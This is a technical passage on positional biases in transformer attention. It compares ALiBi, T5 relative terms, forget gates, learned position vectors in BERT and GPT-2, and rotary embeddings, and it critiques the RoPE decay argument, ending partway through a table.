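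No remedy improved both tests. The logarithmic penalty was by far the best for distant passkeys but among the worst for needles, where default ALiBi did best. Schröder and colleagues think that default ALiBi's flat heads retrieve information while its steep heads handle local context, which would explain why models with only steep or only flat slopes did worse on needles. They recommend either clamping the penalty or giving steep heads an explicit window, which lets a program skip the weights outside it. The variants scored similarly on standard benchmarks. The models were small, so larger ones may behave differently.

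Underflow also matters for what ALiBi models can compute in principle. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025), a proof shows that any head with a positive slope and a fixed number format attends only within a finite window. With fixed precision, content scores cannot exceed some maximum S. There is also a score s₀ so low that its exponential rounds to zero. The penalty brings even a perfect match down to s₀ at a distance of

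(S − s₀) ÷ slope

If S were 10 and s₀ were −92, the window would be 204 tokens at slope 1/2 and about 26,000 at slope 1/256. Several layers can pass information from one window to the next, but with a fixed number of layers the range is still finite.

Jerad and colleagues suggest that ALiBi helps with overwritten memory by approximating rightmost tie-breaking, but an ALiBi head can favour the latest write only while that write is inside its window. If enough other tokens follow the write, a model whose slopes are all positive can no longer retrieve it. The flattest default head has a window longer than many texts, though, so in practice a model is likely to reach the limits of its content margins first.

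### Comparison with human reading times

Human memory for recent words also fades, and ALiBi's exponential decay has the same shape as the decay in ACT-R, a long-standing model of human cognition. ALiBi might therefore make a language model's predictions more like a reader's. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024) tested this in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* using surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word. People tend to spend longer on words with high surprisal.

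They trained small models with two layers and four heads, giving the heads slopes of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256. They then used the models' surprisal to predict reading times in six English datasets, from eye-tracking and from experiments in which readers reveal one word at a time. They measured how much surprisal improved the fit of a statistical model that already included factors such as word length and frequency.

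The improvement was 2,149 for a model with rotary embeddings and 2,553 for a model trained with ALiBi. Adding ALiBi to the rotary model after training lowered its improvement to 2,088. The penalty therefore helped only when the model could adapt its content scores to it during training.

The mixture of slopes also improved the fit. When all heads had the same slope, the model fit better than the rotary model at slopes 1/4 and 1, but never as well as with the mixture. The heads seemed to specialise somewhat. Scores from verbs to their subjects and objects were highest in the steepest heads. For pronouns and other words that refer back to something earlier, often at a greater distance, the highest second-layer scores were in the head with slope 1/16.

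This suggests that a mixture of fast and slow decay may resemble something in human reading, but a simpler explanation is that the ALiBi model was better at predicting text. Among these small models, better prediction generally went with a better fit to reading times. About three fifths of the improvement in fit came from one dataset, in which 14 people read an Agatha Christie novel, while a dataset of newspaper editorials showed almost no improvement.

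### Learned and content-dependent penalties

ALiBi's penalty does not depend on the text or the training data. Other designs also add a positional term to the attention score, but training or content determines its size.

The T5 language model learns a number for each distance and adds it to the score, as Press and colleagues describe. Past a certain distance, several distances share one number. These numbers need not fall with distance. If training gives distance 100 a higher number than distance 10, the head favours the farther of our two matches. Training could also make the head favour any single distance that has its own number. If two matches are at distances that share a number, the positional term favours neither.

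T5's more flexible distance terms did not improve prediction in the comparison by Press and colleagues. On Wikipedia text, with inputs of 3,072 tokens, a model with T5's terms had a perplexity of 18.01, against 17.60 for ALiBi. The T5 method also extrapolated less well. When a model trained on 512 tokens used a sliding window of 3,072, its perplexity rose from 17.92 to 30.77, while ALiBi's hardly changed. Training with T5's terms took at least twice as long as with the wave-like vectors, although another team using different hardware and software found a slowdown of only 8.7%.

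In 2022, Chi and colleagues introduced KERPLE, which generalises ALiBi to a family of penalties. According to Schröder and colleagues, KERPLE's developers concentrated on penalties that grow with the logarithm or a power of distance. Either kind can be much weaker than ALiBi's at long range, but as long as the penalty keeps growing with distance, the nearer of two tokens that match the query equally well still scores higher.

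The Forgetting Transformer makes the penalty depend on the text. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, give each head a forget gate, which computes a number between 0 and 1 from each token's vector. A key's weight, before normalisation, is multiplied by the gates of all the tokens after it, up to and including the query's own. In terms of scores:

penalty = −(sum of the logarithms of those gates)

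ALiBi is the special case in which every gate equals exp(−slope). The gates are then 0.61 at slope 1/2 and 0.996 at slope 1/256.

Only the gates at positions 901 to 990 affect the tie between our matches at positions 900 and 990, because later gates reduce both weights by the same factor. If all 90 gates are 0.999, the gap between their scores is 0.09 and the head treats the matches almost alike. But if one of those tokens, perhaps the start of a new document, has a gate of 0.01, the gap rises to 4.7 and the nearer match gets 109 times the weight of the other. The head can keep old information through a long passage and drop it at a single token, whereas an ALiBi head loses it at a constant rate.

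Gates cannot exceed 1, so the Forgetting Transformer never favours the farther of two equal matches either. To test whether this recency preference harms long-range retrieval, Lin and colleagues trained models with 760 million parameters on texts of 16,384 tokens, using forget gates in place of rotary embeddings. The models retrieved a planted sentence almost perfectly at any distance within the training length. Some heads decayed fast and attended locally, but others decayed slowly enough to attend across the whole text.

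Retrieval beyond the training length depended on training details and often got worse with longer training. Lin and colleagues also report that gates computed from the text work better than ALiBi's fixed decay. This is plausible because a gate can learn to copy ALiBi or do something else.

Favouring a distant key because of its content requires a penalty that applies to particular keys. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* contrasts the forget gate with selective attention, in which a token's penalty grows each time later tokens attend to it in a chosen head. If the match at position 990 has a large penalty and the match at position 900 does not, the farther match can score higher. The outcome depends on which tokens have already received attention, not on which match came earlier, so this is not a primacy preference.

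## Learned position vectors

T5 learns a number for each distance between query and key. GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) and BERT (Google, 2018) instead learn a vector for each position and add it to the token's embedding before the first layer. BERT is trained to fill in hidden words and has no causal mask, so its tokens attend both backwards and forwards.

The smallest GPT-2 has 1,024 position vectors of 768 numbers each. They start out random, and training adjusts them like any other weights. The design does not encode the fact that position 990 is closer to position 1,000 than position 900 is. Attention scores have no separate positional term, so position can affect them only through the queries and keys.

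### The four terms of a first-layer score

In the first layer, a query is the sum of two parts, one computed from the token's embedding and the other from its position vector. A key has the same two parts. Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, multiply out the product of query and key, which splits the score into four terms. With the query's part named first and d for the number of coordinates in the head:

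score = (content·content + content·position + position·content + position·position) ÷ √d

If the same token appears at positions 900 and 990, its two keys have the same content part and differ only in the position part.

| Term | Query part | Key part | Effect on the gap between the matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content–content | token | token | cancels |
| Content–position | token | position | can favour either match |
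| Position–content | position | token | cancels |
| Position–position | position | position | can favour either match |

The two remaining terms share the same key parts, so they combine into one expression:

gap = query · (position part of key 990 − position part of key 900) ÷ √d

The query here includes both its content and its position. Training sets all three vectors in this expression, so the gap can be positive, negative or zero, and can differ between queries.

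This expansion leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector before it reaches the head. GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates from each coordinate, then divides by their standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on both the token and the position, so the content terms of our two matches don't cancel exactly. Gibson (2025) shows that the lengths of GPT-2's position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 tokens, so the error should be small at most positions.

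### One position feature, two directions

Suppose the position part of each key has a single useful coordinate, equal to j/n for the key at position j in a context of n tokens. The query multiplies it by a factor w, so position adds w × j/n to the score. With n = 1,000 and w = 10, two equally good matches at positions 990 and 900 get 9.9 and 9.0. This difference of 0.9 gives the later match about 2.5 times the attention weight of the earlier one. With w = −10, the earlier match has the same advantage.

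| Position feature of the key | Weight w | Added at 900 | Added at 990 | Nearer to farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| j/1,000 | 10 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 2.5 to 1 |
| j/1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| j/1,000 | −10 | −9.0 | −9.9 | 1 to 2.5 |
| 1 at position 900, otherwise 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 to 148 |

With w = 10, this head behaves exactly like an ALiBi head with a slope of 0.01. But ALiBi's slope is fixed and always positive, while w comes from the query. A head could learn w = 10 for "currently" and w = −10 for "originally", so that it favours the latest match for "currently" and the earliest for "originally". w could also depend on the query's position, so that, for example, the head favours recent tokens only late in a text.

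The head in the last row of the table favours position 900 wherever the query is, so it has neither a recency nor a primacy preference. The position–position term can also favour a fixed offset, such as the previous token, if the head learns to match each position with the one before it.

All this holds exactly only in the first layer, because later layers receive the position vectors mixed with whatever earlier heads have gathered.

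### What BERT learned

Researchers first studied these learned preferences closely in BERT.

Ke and his co-authors plotted the four terms for a sample of sentences in a trained BERT. The two cross terms, content–position and position–content, looked uniform, with no strong link between particular words and particular positions. They point out that BERT's training inputs combine sentences randomly, so a word can appear almost anywhere. A BERT head could therefore favour nearby tokens for one word and distant tokens for another, but this is apparently not typical.

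They then removed the cross terms and gave words and positions separate query and key matrices. The average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 82.96 to 84.47. The new design also treated the special token at the start of BERT's input differently, so the gain doesn't show that the cross terms do harm. More than half of the gain came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical.

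In *On Position Embeddings in BERT*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2021) gave BERT inputs made of one word repeated many times, so any difference in first-layer attention had to come from position. They averaged the attention over all heads in the layer and 300 random words. Nearby copies got more attention than distant ones, about equally in both directions.

One study measured how far attention departs from a steady fall with distance, where 0 is a perfectly steady fall. BERT with learned position vectors scored 0.02 over the first 20 tokens of distance and 0.25 over all distances. Without any position encoding, the scores were 0.14 and 0.54. So the preference for nearby tokens was quite regular at short range and much less so further away.

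A second measure was 0 if attention depended only on distance, not absolute position. BERT scored 0.014 when Wang and colleagues left out the special start token, but 0.50 when they included it. BERT had learned to rely almost entirely on distance for ordinary tokens, but to treat the start token's fixed position differently. Wang and colleagues think this flexibility helps explain why learned position vectors did better than distance-based encodings on classification tasks, where BERT uses the start token to represent the whole input.

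### What GPT-2 learned

Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three dimensions account for 90% of the variance among the smallest GPT-2 model's 1,024 position vectors. Plotted in those dimensions, successive positions form a helix. The same shape appeared clearly in eight of the nine GPT-2 models he examined, including five that Stanford had trained. Token embeddings lie mostly outside these three dimensions, which should make it easier for a head to read position and content separately.

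A point moving along a helix circles while advancing steadily in one direction. A head could use the steady advance as a feature like j/n. The circular part can give scores that depend on distance, because the dot product of two points on a circle depends only on the angle between them.

In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of score in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2. Their calculation used the model's weights and included layer normalisation. GPT-2 adds a trained constant vector, called a bias, to every query. The bias multiplies the content and position parts of each key, so the score has six terms instead of four.

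The bias–position term rose almost linearly with the key's position j, roughly as w × j/n with the same positive w for every query, so GPT-2 had in effect learned something close to ALiBi's penalty. The position–position term rose and fell in waves but was also high for keys near the query. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and applied the softmax, the weight concentrated on nearby tokens and the waves almost disappeared.

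Removing either of the two purely positional terms, or the content–content term, changed the attention weights substantially. So did removing the product of the bias and the key's content, although this term adds the same amount to the scores of two copies of a token. Removing either cross term had less effect, as in BERT. This suggests that these heads have much the same positional preference whichever token is the query.

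On web text, head 7's actual attention for queries at position 500 closely followed the positional prediction and went mostly to the nearest tokens (GPT-2's 12 heads per layer are numbered from 0). This head seems to join pieces of words. For a query at "iens", the token with the highest content–content term in the 50,257-token vocabulary is " sap", which completes "sapiens". If " sap" occurs twice in a text, the right piece is the one directly before the query, so training on ordinary text rewards this head for favouring recent tokens.

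Head 1 didn't follow the prediction. It responds strongly to copies of the query's own token. Its content–content scores ranged from about −50 to 100 before division by 8, while the position–position term varied by only about 40. Content can therefore outweigh position in such a head, but position still affects how attention is divided between two copies of the same token.

*Positional kernels of attention heads* compares all 12 first-layer heads on this point. For each head, it calculates the attention a query would give if every token had identical content. The heads fall into three groups:

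- Heads 3, 4 and 7 attend mainly to the last few tokens.
- Heads 0, 1, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 favour recent tokens, but their attention decays slowly.
- Heads 5 and 11 spread their attention almost evenly.

Earlier research had identified heads 1, 5 and 10 as duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token. If the token at position 1,000 also appeared at 900 and 990, heads 1 and 10 would favour the copy at 990, while head 5 would attend to both almost equally. One layer of GPT-2 can therefore attend both to nearby copies and to copies anywhere in the text. The patterns changed little from one query to another, which fits the weak cross terms.

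For later layers, *Positional kernels of attention heads* estimates the positional part of each key by averaging keys at the same position over about 500 texts. These estimates are rougher, because later layers can compute new information about position, such as how many sentences came before. By this estimate, three heads in layer 5 have almost no preference for any position. They are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it.

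### The first position in GPT-2

The first position is an exception in GPT-2 too, partly because of layer normalisation. Kamoda and colleagues found that the numbers in the first position vector vary much more than those in other position vectors, so layer normalisation divides the first key by a much larger number. The key's positional score is negative before this division, so a larger divisor raises it. For example, dividing −40 by 2 gives −20, but dividing it by 10 gives −4. The first token therefore gets an unusually high score whatever the token is, which makes it a natural attention sink.

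As a text gets longer, the rising bias–position term increases the scores of recent tokens, and in some heads they overtake the first token's score. The effect that favours the first token does not favour position 900 over position 990, since both have position vectors of ordinary size.

### Averages over a whole model

In *HoPE*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2024) trained a 125-million-parameter model with learned position vectors on texts of 512 tokens. They then gave it 5,000 inputs, each made of a start marker followed by one random token repeated to fill the context, and averaged the attention scores at each position over all layers and heads. Scores fell with distance among nearby tokens but were higher again for the first tokens of the input, which gave a U-shaped curve.

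On such a curve, the nearer of two matches scores higher if both are close to the query, and the earlier one scores higher if both are close to the start, so no single preference for recent or early tokens holds across the whole range.

The position vectors' contribution to the curve is harder to determine. After the first layer, the repeated tokens differ in content, because each has attended to a different number of copies and given a different share of its attention to the start marker. Sinks near the start could also raise the scores there. Chen and colleagues found similar curves with rotary embeddings and with KERPLE, which suggests learned position vectors are not the only cause. They say most heads behaved alike, but an average can't show differences like those among GPT-2's first-layer heads.

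### Nothing beyond the trained length

Each learned position vector is a row in a table, and GPT-2's table ends at position 1,023, counting from 0. Position 1,024 has no vector, so the model cannot compute a query or key there. ALiBi's penalties and the original transformer's fixed wave-like vectors come from formulas that work at any distance or position, though this does not guarantee that a model uses the resulting values well.

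A programmer could add more rows, but they would be untrained. If the new rows were random, the gap between two matches in that region would be random too. Continuing the helix would be a better guess, though no part of the model has been trained to use it that far out.

GPT-2's last position vector appears to be undertrained. The position–position scores before normalisation are almost the same for queries at positions 1,019 to 1,022, but they are flat and close to zero for the query at position 1,023. Kamoda and colleagues suspect that the model never learned to predict from this position, because that would have required a 1,025th token as the answer. There was also no later query that could attend to this position as a key.

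Position vectors within the length limit can also get unequal amounts of training. BERT is usually trained on inputs of 128 tokens first and 512 tokens later, so the vectors for positions beyond 128 get less training. Wang and colleagues report a minor discrepancy between positions up to 128 and those beyond it.

*Multiplicative Position-aware Transformer Models for Language Understanding* (2021) says that learned position vectors worked well on many tasks despite their fixed length limit, because most systems capped the length of their inputs anyway. Text longer than the limit has to be cut into windows, and a match outside the current window gets no attention. Gibson notes that most current models no longer add position vectors to embeddings.

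## Does rotary embedding make attention decay with distance?

Most current language models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each head's queries and keys, instead of learned position vectors. Su, Lu and colleagues introduced the method in *RoFormer* (2021) and claimed that it makes attention scores decay as the query and key move apart. But the rotary formula also allows scores to rise with distance or peak at any given distance, depending on angles that the model learns in training. Unlike ALiBi, RoPE therefore need not give the nearer of two equal matches a higher score.

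### The score as a sum of waves

RoPE divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs, called rotary channels, so a head with 128 coordinates has 64 channels. We can picture each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position m, RoPE turns the arrow through an angle of m × frequency. Each channel has its own fixed frequency, in radians per token:

frequency of channel c = base^(−2c/d), for c = 0, 1, 2, ...

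Here d is the number of coordinates, and Su and colleagues set the base to 10,000. The fastest channel turns by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token, and the slowest by slightly more than 0.0001 radians.

The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Rotation leaves the lengths alone and changes only the angle. Suppose that the key's arrow starts ahead of the query's by an angle called the phase. For a query at position i and a key at position j, RoPE turns the query's arrow by i × frequency and the key's by j × frequency. The query therefore gains (i − j) × frequency on the key, and the channel contributes this to the score:

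amplitude × cos(frequency × distance − phase)

The amplitude is the product of the two lengths divided by the usual √d. The head's score is the sum over all channels. The absolute positions cancel, as Su and colleagues intended.

A channel's contribution peaks at a distance equal to its phase divided by its frequency, and again after every full turn. A full turn takes 6.3 tokens at frequency 1, 628 at 0.01 and about 62,800 at 0.0001. The designers fix the frequencies, while the trained query and key matrices determine the amplitudes and phases.

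The two matches at distances 10 and 100 have the same key vector, so they have the same amplitude and phase in every channel. Suppose only one channel, with amplitude 10, determines which match gets the higher score.

| Frequency | Phase | Score at 10 | Score at 100 | Higher score | Ratio of weights, near to far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | near, by 0.0005 | 1.0005 to 1 |
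| 0.01 | 0 | 9.95 | 5.40 | near, by 4.5 | 94 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −8.39 | 8.62 | far, by 17 | 1 to 24 million |
| 0.01 | 1 | 6.22 | 10.00 | far, by 3.8 | 1 to 44 |
| 0.001 | −π/2 | −0.10 | −1.00 | near, by 0.9 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 0.001 | π/2 | 0.10 | 1.00 | far, by 0.9 | 1 to 2.5 |

In the third row, the far key scores higher because 100 radians is close to a whole number of turns and 10 radians is not. At distance 103, the same channel would give a score of −7.8. In the fourth row, a phase of 1 radian puts the peak at a distance of exactly 100 tokens.

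The last two rows show a slow channel whose arrows start a quarter turn apart. Over short distances, its score changes almost linearly with distance, so it works like ALiBi with a slope of 0.01. Reversing the sign of the phase reverses the slope, and the head then favours the earlier match, which an ALiBi head can't do.

### The argument for decay

Su and colleagues express each channel's amplitude and phase as a complex number h, an arrow whose length is the amplitude and whose direction depends on the phase. Distance enters through a second set of arrows, each of length 1, which turn at the channels' frequencies. Let S₁ be the first of these unit arrows, S₂ the sum of the first two, and so on. A standard rearrangement, summation by parts, then turns a sum over the h's into a sum over the differences between neighbouring h's. It gives an upper bound:

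size of score ≤ (largest change in h between neighbouring channels) × (|S₁| + |S₂| + ... )

The step from the last channel's h to zero also counts as a change between neighbours.

Only the second factor depends on distance. At distance 0 all the unit arrows point the same way, so their sums are as long as possible. As distance grows, the arrows spread out and partly cancel. Su and colleagues plot distances up to about 250 tokens, over which the average length of the sums falls from about 20 to less than 10. They conclude that the dot product of query and key decays with distance, which they say fits the intuition that distant tokens should be less connected.

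The rearrangement and the inequality are correct. Su and colleagues support the fall in the average with a plot rather than a proof, but the plot is convincing over the range it covers. The argument fails at its last step, because a score can rise while its upper bound falls. For example, the score could rise from 1 to 5 while the bound drops from 100 to 50.

The bound is also very loose. If a head has the same amplitude A in all 64 channels, its score can never exceed 64 × A at any distance. The largest change in h is at least A, since the last step goes from amplitude A to zero, so the bound is at least 64 × A times the average length of the sums. Even where that average falls to 8, the bound is at least eight times the highest score the head could produce, so it doesn't limit the score. The bound is informative only if amplitude and phase change gradually from one channel to the next,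 which RoPE's design doesn't ensure.

The inequality also bounds only the absolute value of the score. If a score changes from −20 to −5, its absolute value shrinks, but the key's attention weight rises relative to that of a key whose score is unchanged.

Later papers have repeated the faulty step. *CoCA* (2023) restates the bound and infers from its decay that the attention score also decays. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also cites the bound as the reason RoPE makes a model attend more to closer tokens.

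### Equal vectors put every phase at zero

Many discussions illustrate decay with a query and key whose coordinates are all 1. Barbero and colleagues attribute this illustration to Su and colleagues, although the figure in *RoFormer* shows the upper bound rather than the scores. Barbero and colleagues plot the scores, which do decay with distance for these vectors.

When query and key are equal, their arrows point the same way in every channel, so every phase is 0. Each cosine then has its maximum at distance 0, and so does the score. With 128 coordinates, all equal to 1, the score is

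2 × (sum of cos(frequency × distance) over the 64 channels) ÷ √128

This is 11.3 at distance 0, 7.6 at distance 10 and 5.4 at distance 100. The nearer of our two matches scores 2.2 higher than the other and gets nearly nine times its weight.

The all-ones example shows real decay, but it assumes zero phases and equal amplitudes. If most of the amplitude were in the fastest channel, the far match would score higher even with zero phases, as in the third row of the table. Ordinary RoPE models don't force the phases to be zero. *CoCA* does, by constraining queries and keys so that the angle between them starts at zero in every channel, and it derives a tighter bound for that case.

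### A peak at any distance, and no trend for random vectors

Barbero and colleagues prove two results against the idea that RoPE imposes decay. Their Proposition 3.1 says that for any non-zero query and any distance r, there is a key whose score is highest at exactly that distance. To build the key, they copy the query and turn each channel ahead by r × frequency. The score is then a sum of terms of the form

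(squared length of the query's arrow) × cos(frequency × (distance − r))

The cosines all equal 1 only at distance r, because none of RoPE's frequencies completes a whole number of turns in a whole number of tokens. A head could therefore attend more strongly to a match 100 tokens back than to an identical one 10 tokens back.

The proposition sets no minimum on how much the peak stands out. With an amplitude of 10 in a channel of frequency 0.0001, a key built to score highest at a distance of 100 tokens scores only 0.0004 higher there than at 10 tokens. A usable peak needs some amplitude in higher-frequency channels. The proposition also shows only that such keys are possible, not how often trained heads use them.

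Proposition 3.2 shows that if the coordinates of the query and key are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected score is 0 at every distance. Rotating such a key doesn't change its distribution, so neither the mean nor the spread of the scores depends on distance. Under ALiBi, the same random vectors would have an expected score of −slope × distance.

Barbero and colleagues confirmed the result with simulated vectors. They also fixed one random query and one random key, changed only the distance between them, and again saw no clear decay. They explain that decay appears when a query and key start aligned, because rotation can then only misalign them, but if they start misaligned, rotation can bring them closer to alignment and raise the score.

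Together the propositions show that RoPE has no built-in recency preference of the kind that ALiBi has. They are less informative about whether the scores of matching keys decay with distance. A match is by definition a key that scores well, whereas random vectors have an expected score of 0 even at distance 0, so their expected score has no room to decay.

### Keys that resemble the query

Men and colleagues model a match more directly. In their Theorem 1, the coordinates of the query are independent with standard deviation σ, and a similar key is the query plus random noise that averages to zero. They compare its expected score with that of an unrelated key drawn from the same distribution as the query. Before the division by √d, the similar key's advantage is

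2σ² × (sum of cos(frequency × distance) over all channels)

The noise averages to zero, so it doesn't affect the expected scores. In each channel, the similar key's expected score exceeds the unrelated key's by 2σ² × cos(frequency × distance), and summing these differences over all channels gives the formula.

With σ = 1 and 128 coordinates, this is the same sum as for the all-ones vectors. The content margin is 11.3 at distance 0, 7.6 at distance 10 and 5.4 at distance 100. If both matches resemble the query in this way, the nearer one scores 2.2 higher on average. This result is much stronger than the original bound because it describes the expected score itself and allows the vectors to vary.

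It also predicts that when the sum of cosines becomes negative, unrelated keys score higher on average than similar ones. Men and colleagues calculate the smallest base that keeps the sum from going negative up to a given context length. This minimum is about 27,000 for 4,000 tokens, 640,000 for 32,000 tokens, and 510 million for a million tokens. Llama 2's base of 10,000 is below the minimum for its context of 4,096 tokens. Men and colleagues say the limit isn't strict, because stacked layers can pass information further than a single layer can.

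Their experiments agree with the prediction fairly well. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on texts of 32,000 tokens with a range of bases. Perplexity hardly changed with the base, but accuracy on a long-context retrieval test fell sharply when the base was below roughly the predicted value. They also trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch with a base of only 100 and a context of 4,096 tokens. It could retrieve information only from about the last 500 tokens. With that base, even the slowest channel completes a full turn in about 600 tokens, so no channel stays aligned over longer distances.

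These experiments show that fast rotation makes distant content hard to recognise, but they don't test which of two equal matches a head favours. A model may fail to find a match 3,000 tokens away without consistently favouring either of two matches 10 and 100 tokens away.

### One slow channel, nearly aligned

Wu and colleagues derive decay under different conditions. In their Lemma 4.6, they assume that a head uses only the slowest channel, on the grounds that trained models rely mostly on slow channels. They also assume that the query and key start nearly aligned, so that the score peaks within a small number of tokens δ of the query, and that the arrows turn less than half a circle relative to each other over the whole text. At 0.0001 radians per token, the last condition holds for texts of up to about 31,000 tokens.

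Under these conditions, the attention weight lies between two curves of the form

constant × exp(−c × frequency² × distance²)

The square comes from the cosine, since cos(x) is about 1 − x²/2 near its peak. The two curves have different constants to allow for differences in content. If two matches have identical content and both lie between the peak and half a turn past it, the nearer one scores higher, because the cosine falls throughout that range.

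The decay is weak, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. With amplitude 10 and frequency 0.0001, the channel's contribution to the attention score falls by 0.0005 over the first 100 tokens and by 4.6 over the first 10,000. In the ALiBi head with the smallest slope, the score falls by 4.6 in about 1,180 tokens.

"Nearly aligned" is also a stricter condition than it sounds. In a channel of frequency 0.0001, a phase of 0.1 radians, less than 6 degrees, puts the peak 1,000 tokens back. The farther of our two matches then scores higher, but only by 0.0085. A channel this slow has almost no effect on a choice between distances 10 and 100, whatever its phase. A head needs either a much greater amplitude or a faster channel to produce a large gap at that range. The lemma does not cover either of the faster cases in which the channel turns more than half a circle.

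### Whether a match implies alignment

A query and key can match well in content without pointing the same way in every channel. Without rotation, a channel contributes amplitude × cos(phase), and the cosine is the same for a positive and a negative phase. Men and colleagues treat a match as a key that resembles the query, and Wu and colleagues assume small phases. Both would be right to expect a recency preference if a good match in content always meant that the query and key pointed the same way.

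For example, suppose two heads each have a channel with amplitude 10 and frequency 0.01, but the phase is +60 degrees in one head and −60 degrees in the other. Both heads give a content score of 5, which is the score when position plays no part. With +60 degrees, the score peaks at a distance of about 105 tokens, and the farther of our two matches scores 4.1 higher than the nearer one. With −60 degrees, the score starts falling at distance zero, and the nearer match scores 8.7 higher.

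Queries and keys come from separate trained matrices. If a head used one matrix for both, two copies of a token would produce identical arrows and every phase would be 0. With separate matrices, training can turn all of a head's keys by a fixed angle in any channel, which can move the peak away from distance 0. A high content score still requires most of the amplitude to be in channels with phases under 90 degrees, so the arrows must be partly aligned, but not necessarily closely enough to put the peak at distance 0.

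A match doesn't need a high absolute score, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the angles between queries and keys in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B. Before rotation, a head's keys form one tight cluster and its queries another, and the dot product between the clusters is slightly negative on average. The researchers suggest that a matching query and key are roughly at right angles, so their score is near 0, which is higher than the other keys' negative scores.

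If that is right, a typical matching query and key are much less aligned than the pair in the decay arguments. But this is partly an interpretation, because the averages cover queries and keys in general, not just matches. A query and key at right angles overall could also be closely aligned in their slow channels, with the faster channels cancelling out the slow ones' contribution to the dot product.

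The evidence from angles in individual channels is more mixed. *Why RoPE Struggles to Maintain Long-Term Decay in Long Sequences?*, from ICLR Blogposts, reports the share of channels in which query and key start more than 90 degrees apart. For randomly chosen vectors from eight heads in the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the share was between 20% and 30% in seven heads and 52% in the eighth. Independent random vectors would average 50%, so queries and keys clearly tended to align in most of these heads. Heads with a smaller share of obtuse angles also tended to show better decay.

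This supports the decay argument for some heads in one layer. However, counting obtuse angles doesn't distinguish a phase of +60 degrees from one of −60 degrees, and these can lead to opposite preferences.

### Distance curves from trained models

Li and Zhang (2025) tested this fairly directly in *ID-Align*. They point out that Barbero and colleagues' result for random vectors depends on the average query and average key being zero. If the averages aren't zero, the expected score at a given distance equals the score between the average query and the average key at that distance, and that score can rise or fall overall as distance grows.

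They then sampled pairs of queries and keys, before rotation, from every layer of a language model processing Wikipedia articles. They kept each pair fixed, increased the distance between query and key from 0, and averaged the dot products at each distance. They report that the average decayed. This test is good evidence because it changes the distance without changing the content, whereas in ordinary text nearby tokens may also be more relevant.

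If queries and keys are sampled independently, the average reflects what the keys in a head have in common. Wertheimer and colleagues find that this common part is large: in Llama 3, before rotation, one direction accounts on average for over 75% of the total squared length of a head's keys or queries. The common part adds much the same distance-dependent term to every key's score, like the distance term in T5. A fall in the average with distance therefore suggests that RoPE heads learn a recency term.

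But the test used random query-key pairs. When a query matches a key, their score also has a component specific to that pair, which can strengthen the common trend or reverse it. Averaging over pairs may also hide heads that favour distant keys. The result shows that scores tend to decay with distance in trained models, which is compatible with Barbero and colleagues' proofs that RoPE doesn't force this decay.

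Wertheimer and colleagues similarly found that, on average, RoPE made the dot products between queries and keys more negative as the context grew, up to the model's training length. Beyond that length (2,000 tokens for OLMo and 8,000 for Llama 3 and Gemma), the dot products rose again. This suggests that the models learned the decay only for the distances they were trained on, whereas ALiBi's penalty keeps growing at any distance.

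In small models, the average curve turned upwards even within the training length. Chen and colleagues repeated their single-token test with RoPE and found much the same U-shaped curve as with learned position vectors. The same doubts about its cause apply.

With RoPE, though, Chen and colleagues could separate the channels, and they traced the U-shaped pattern mainly to those with frequencies between π/L and 2π/L, where L is the training length. With L = 512, these channels turn by 0.006 to 0.012 radians per token, so they make between half a turn and a full turn within the context. If a channel at the top of this range has a phase of 0, its contribution to the attention score falls to a minimum at a distance of 256 tokens, then rises back to its peak at 512.

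Such a channel can favour either nearer or farther tokens, depending on the distances compared. With amplitude 10, it favours the match at distance 10 over the one at distance 100 by 6.6, but favours a match at distance 500 over one at distance 300 by 18.5. As training went on, these channels accounted for less and less of the overall curve. Chen and colleagues think the model relies on them as a shortcut early in training, and that later training tends to offset them.

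### Papers that still assume decay

Many papers still describe decay as a property of RoPE. *Beyond Real* (2025) does so, citing Su and colleagues. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025) says that raising the base from 10,000 to a value like 500,000 reduces attention decay. The same paragraph cites Barbero and colleagues, but for their findings about frequencies.

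The claim about the base is correct for equal vectors. For the all-ones query and key with 128 coordinates, a base of 500,000 raises the scores at distances 10 and 100 to 8.6 and 6.9, so the gap between our two matches shrinks from 2.2 to 1.7. But for a head whose phases put the peak at 100 tokens, the new base moves the peak farther back in every channel it slows down, unless the model learns new phases to keep it at 100.

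## How trained models use fast and slow rotary frequencies

A rotary head's ability to separate two equal matches depends on which channels its queries and keys use. The frequencies run from 1 radian per token in the fastest channel down to about 1/base in the slowest. Google's Gemma 7B has 128 channels per head and the standard base of 10,000, so each channel turns about 7% more slowly than the one before it.

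### What a fast or slow channel can encode

A cosine can't change by more than its angle does. If we move a key, a channel's contribution to the score therefore changes by at most

amplitude × frequency × change in distance

The table shows the largest gaps that a channel of amplitude 10 can produce, whatever its phase.

| Frequency | Full turns in 8,192 tokens | Largest gap between neighbouring tokens | Largest gap between distances 10 and 100 |
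|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,304 | 9.6 | 17.0 |
| 0.1 | 130 | 1.0 | 19.6 |
| 0.01 | 13 | 0.1 | 8.7 |
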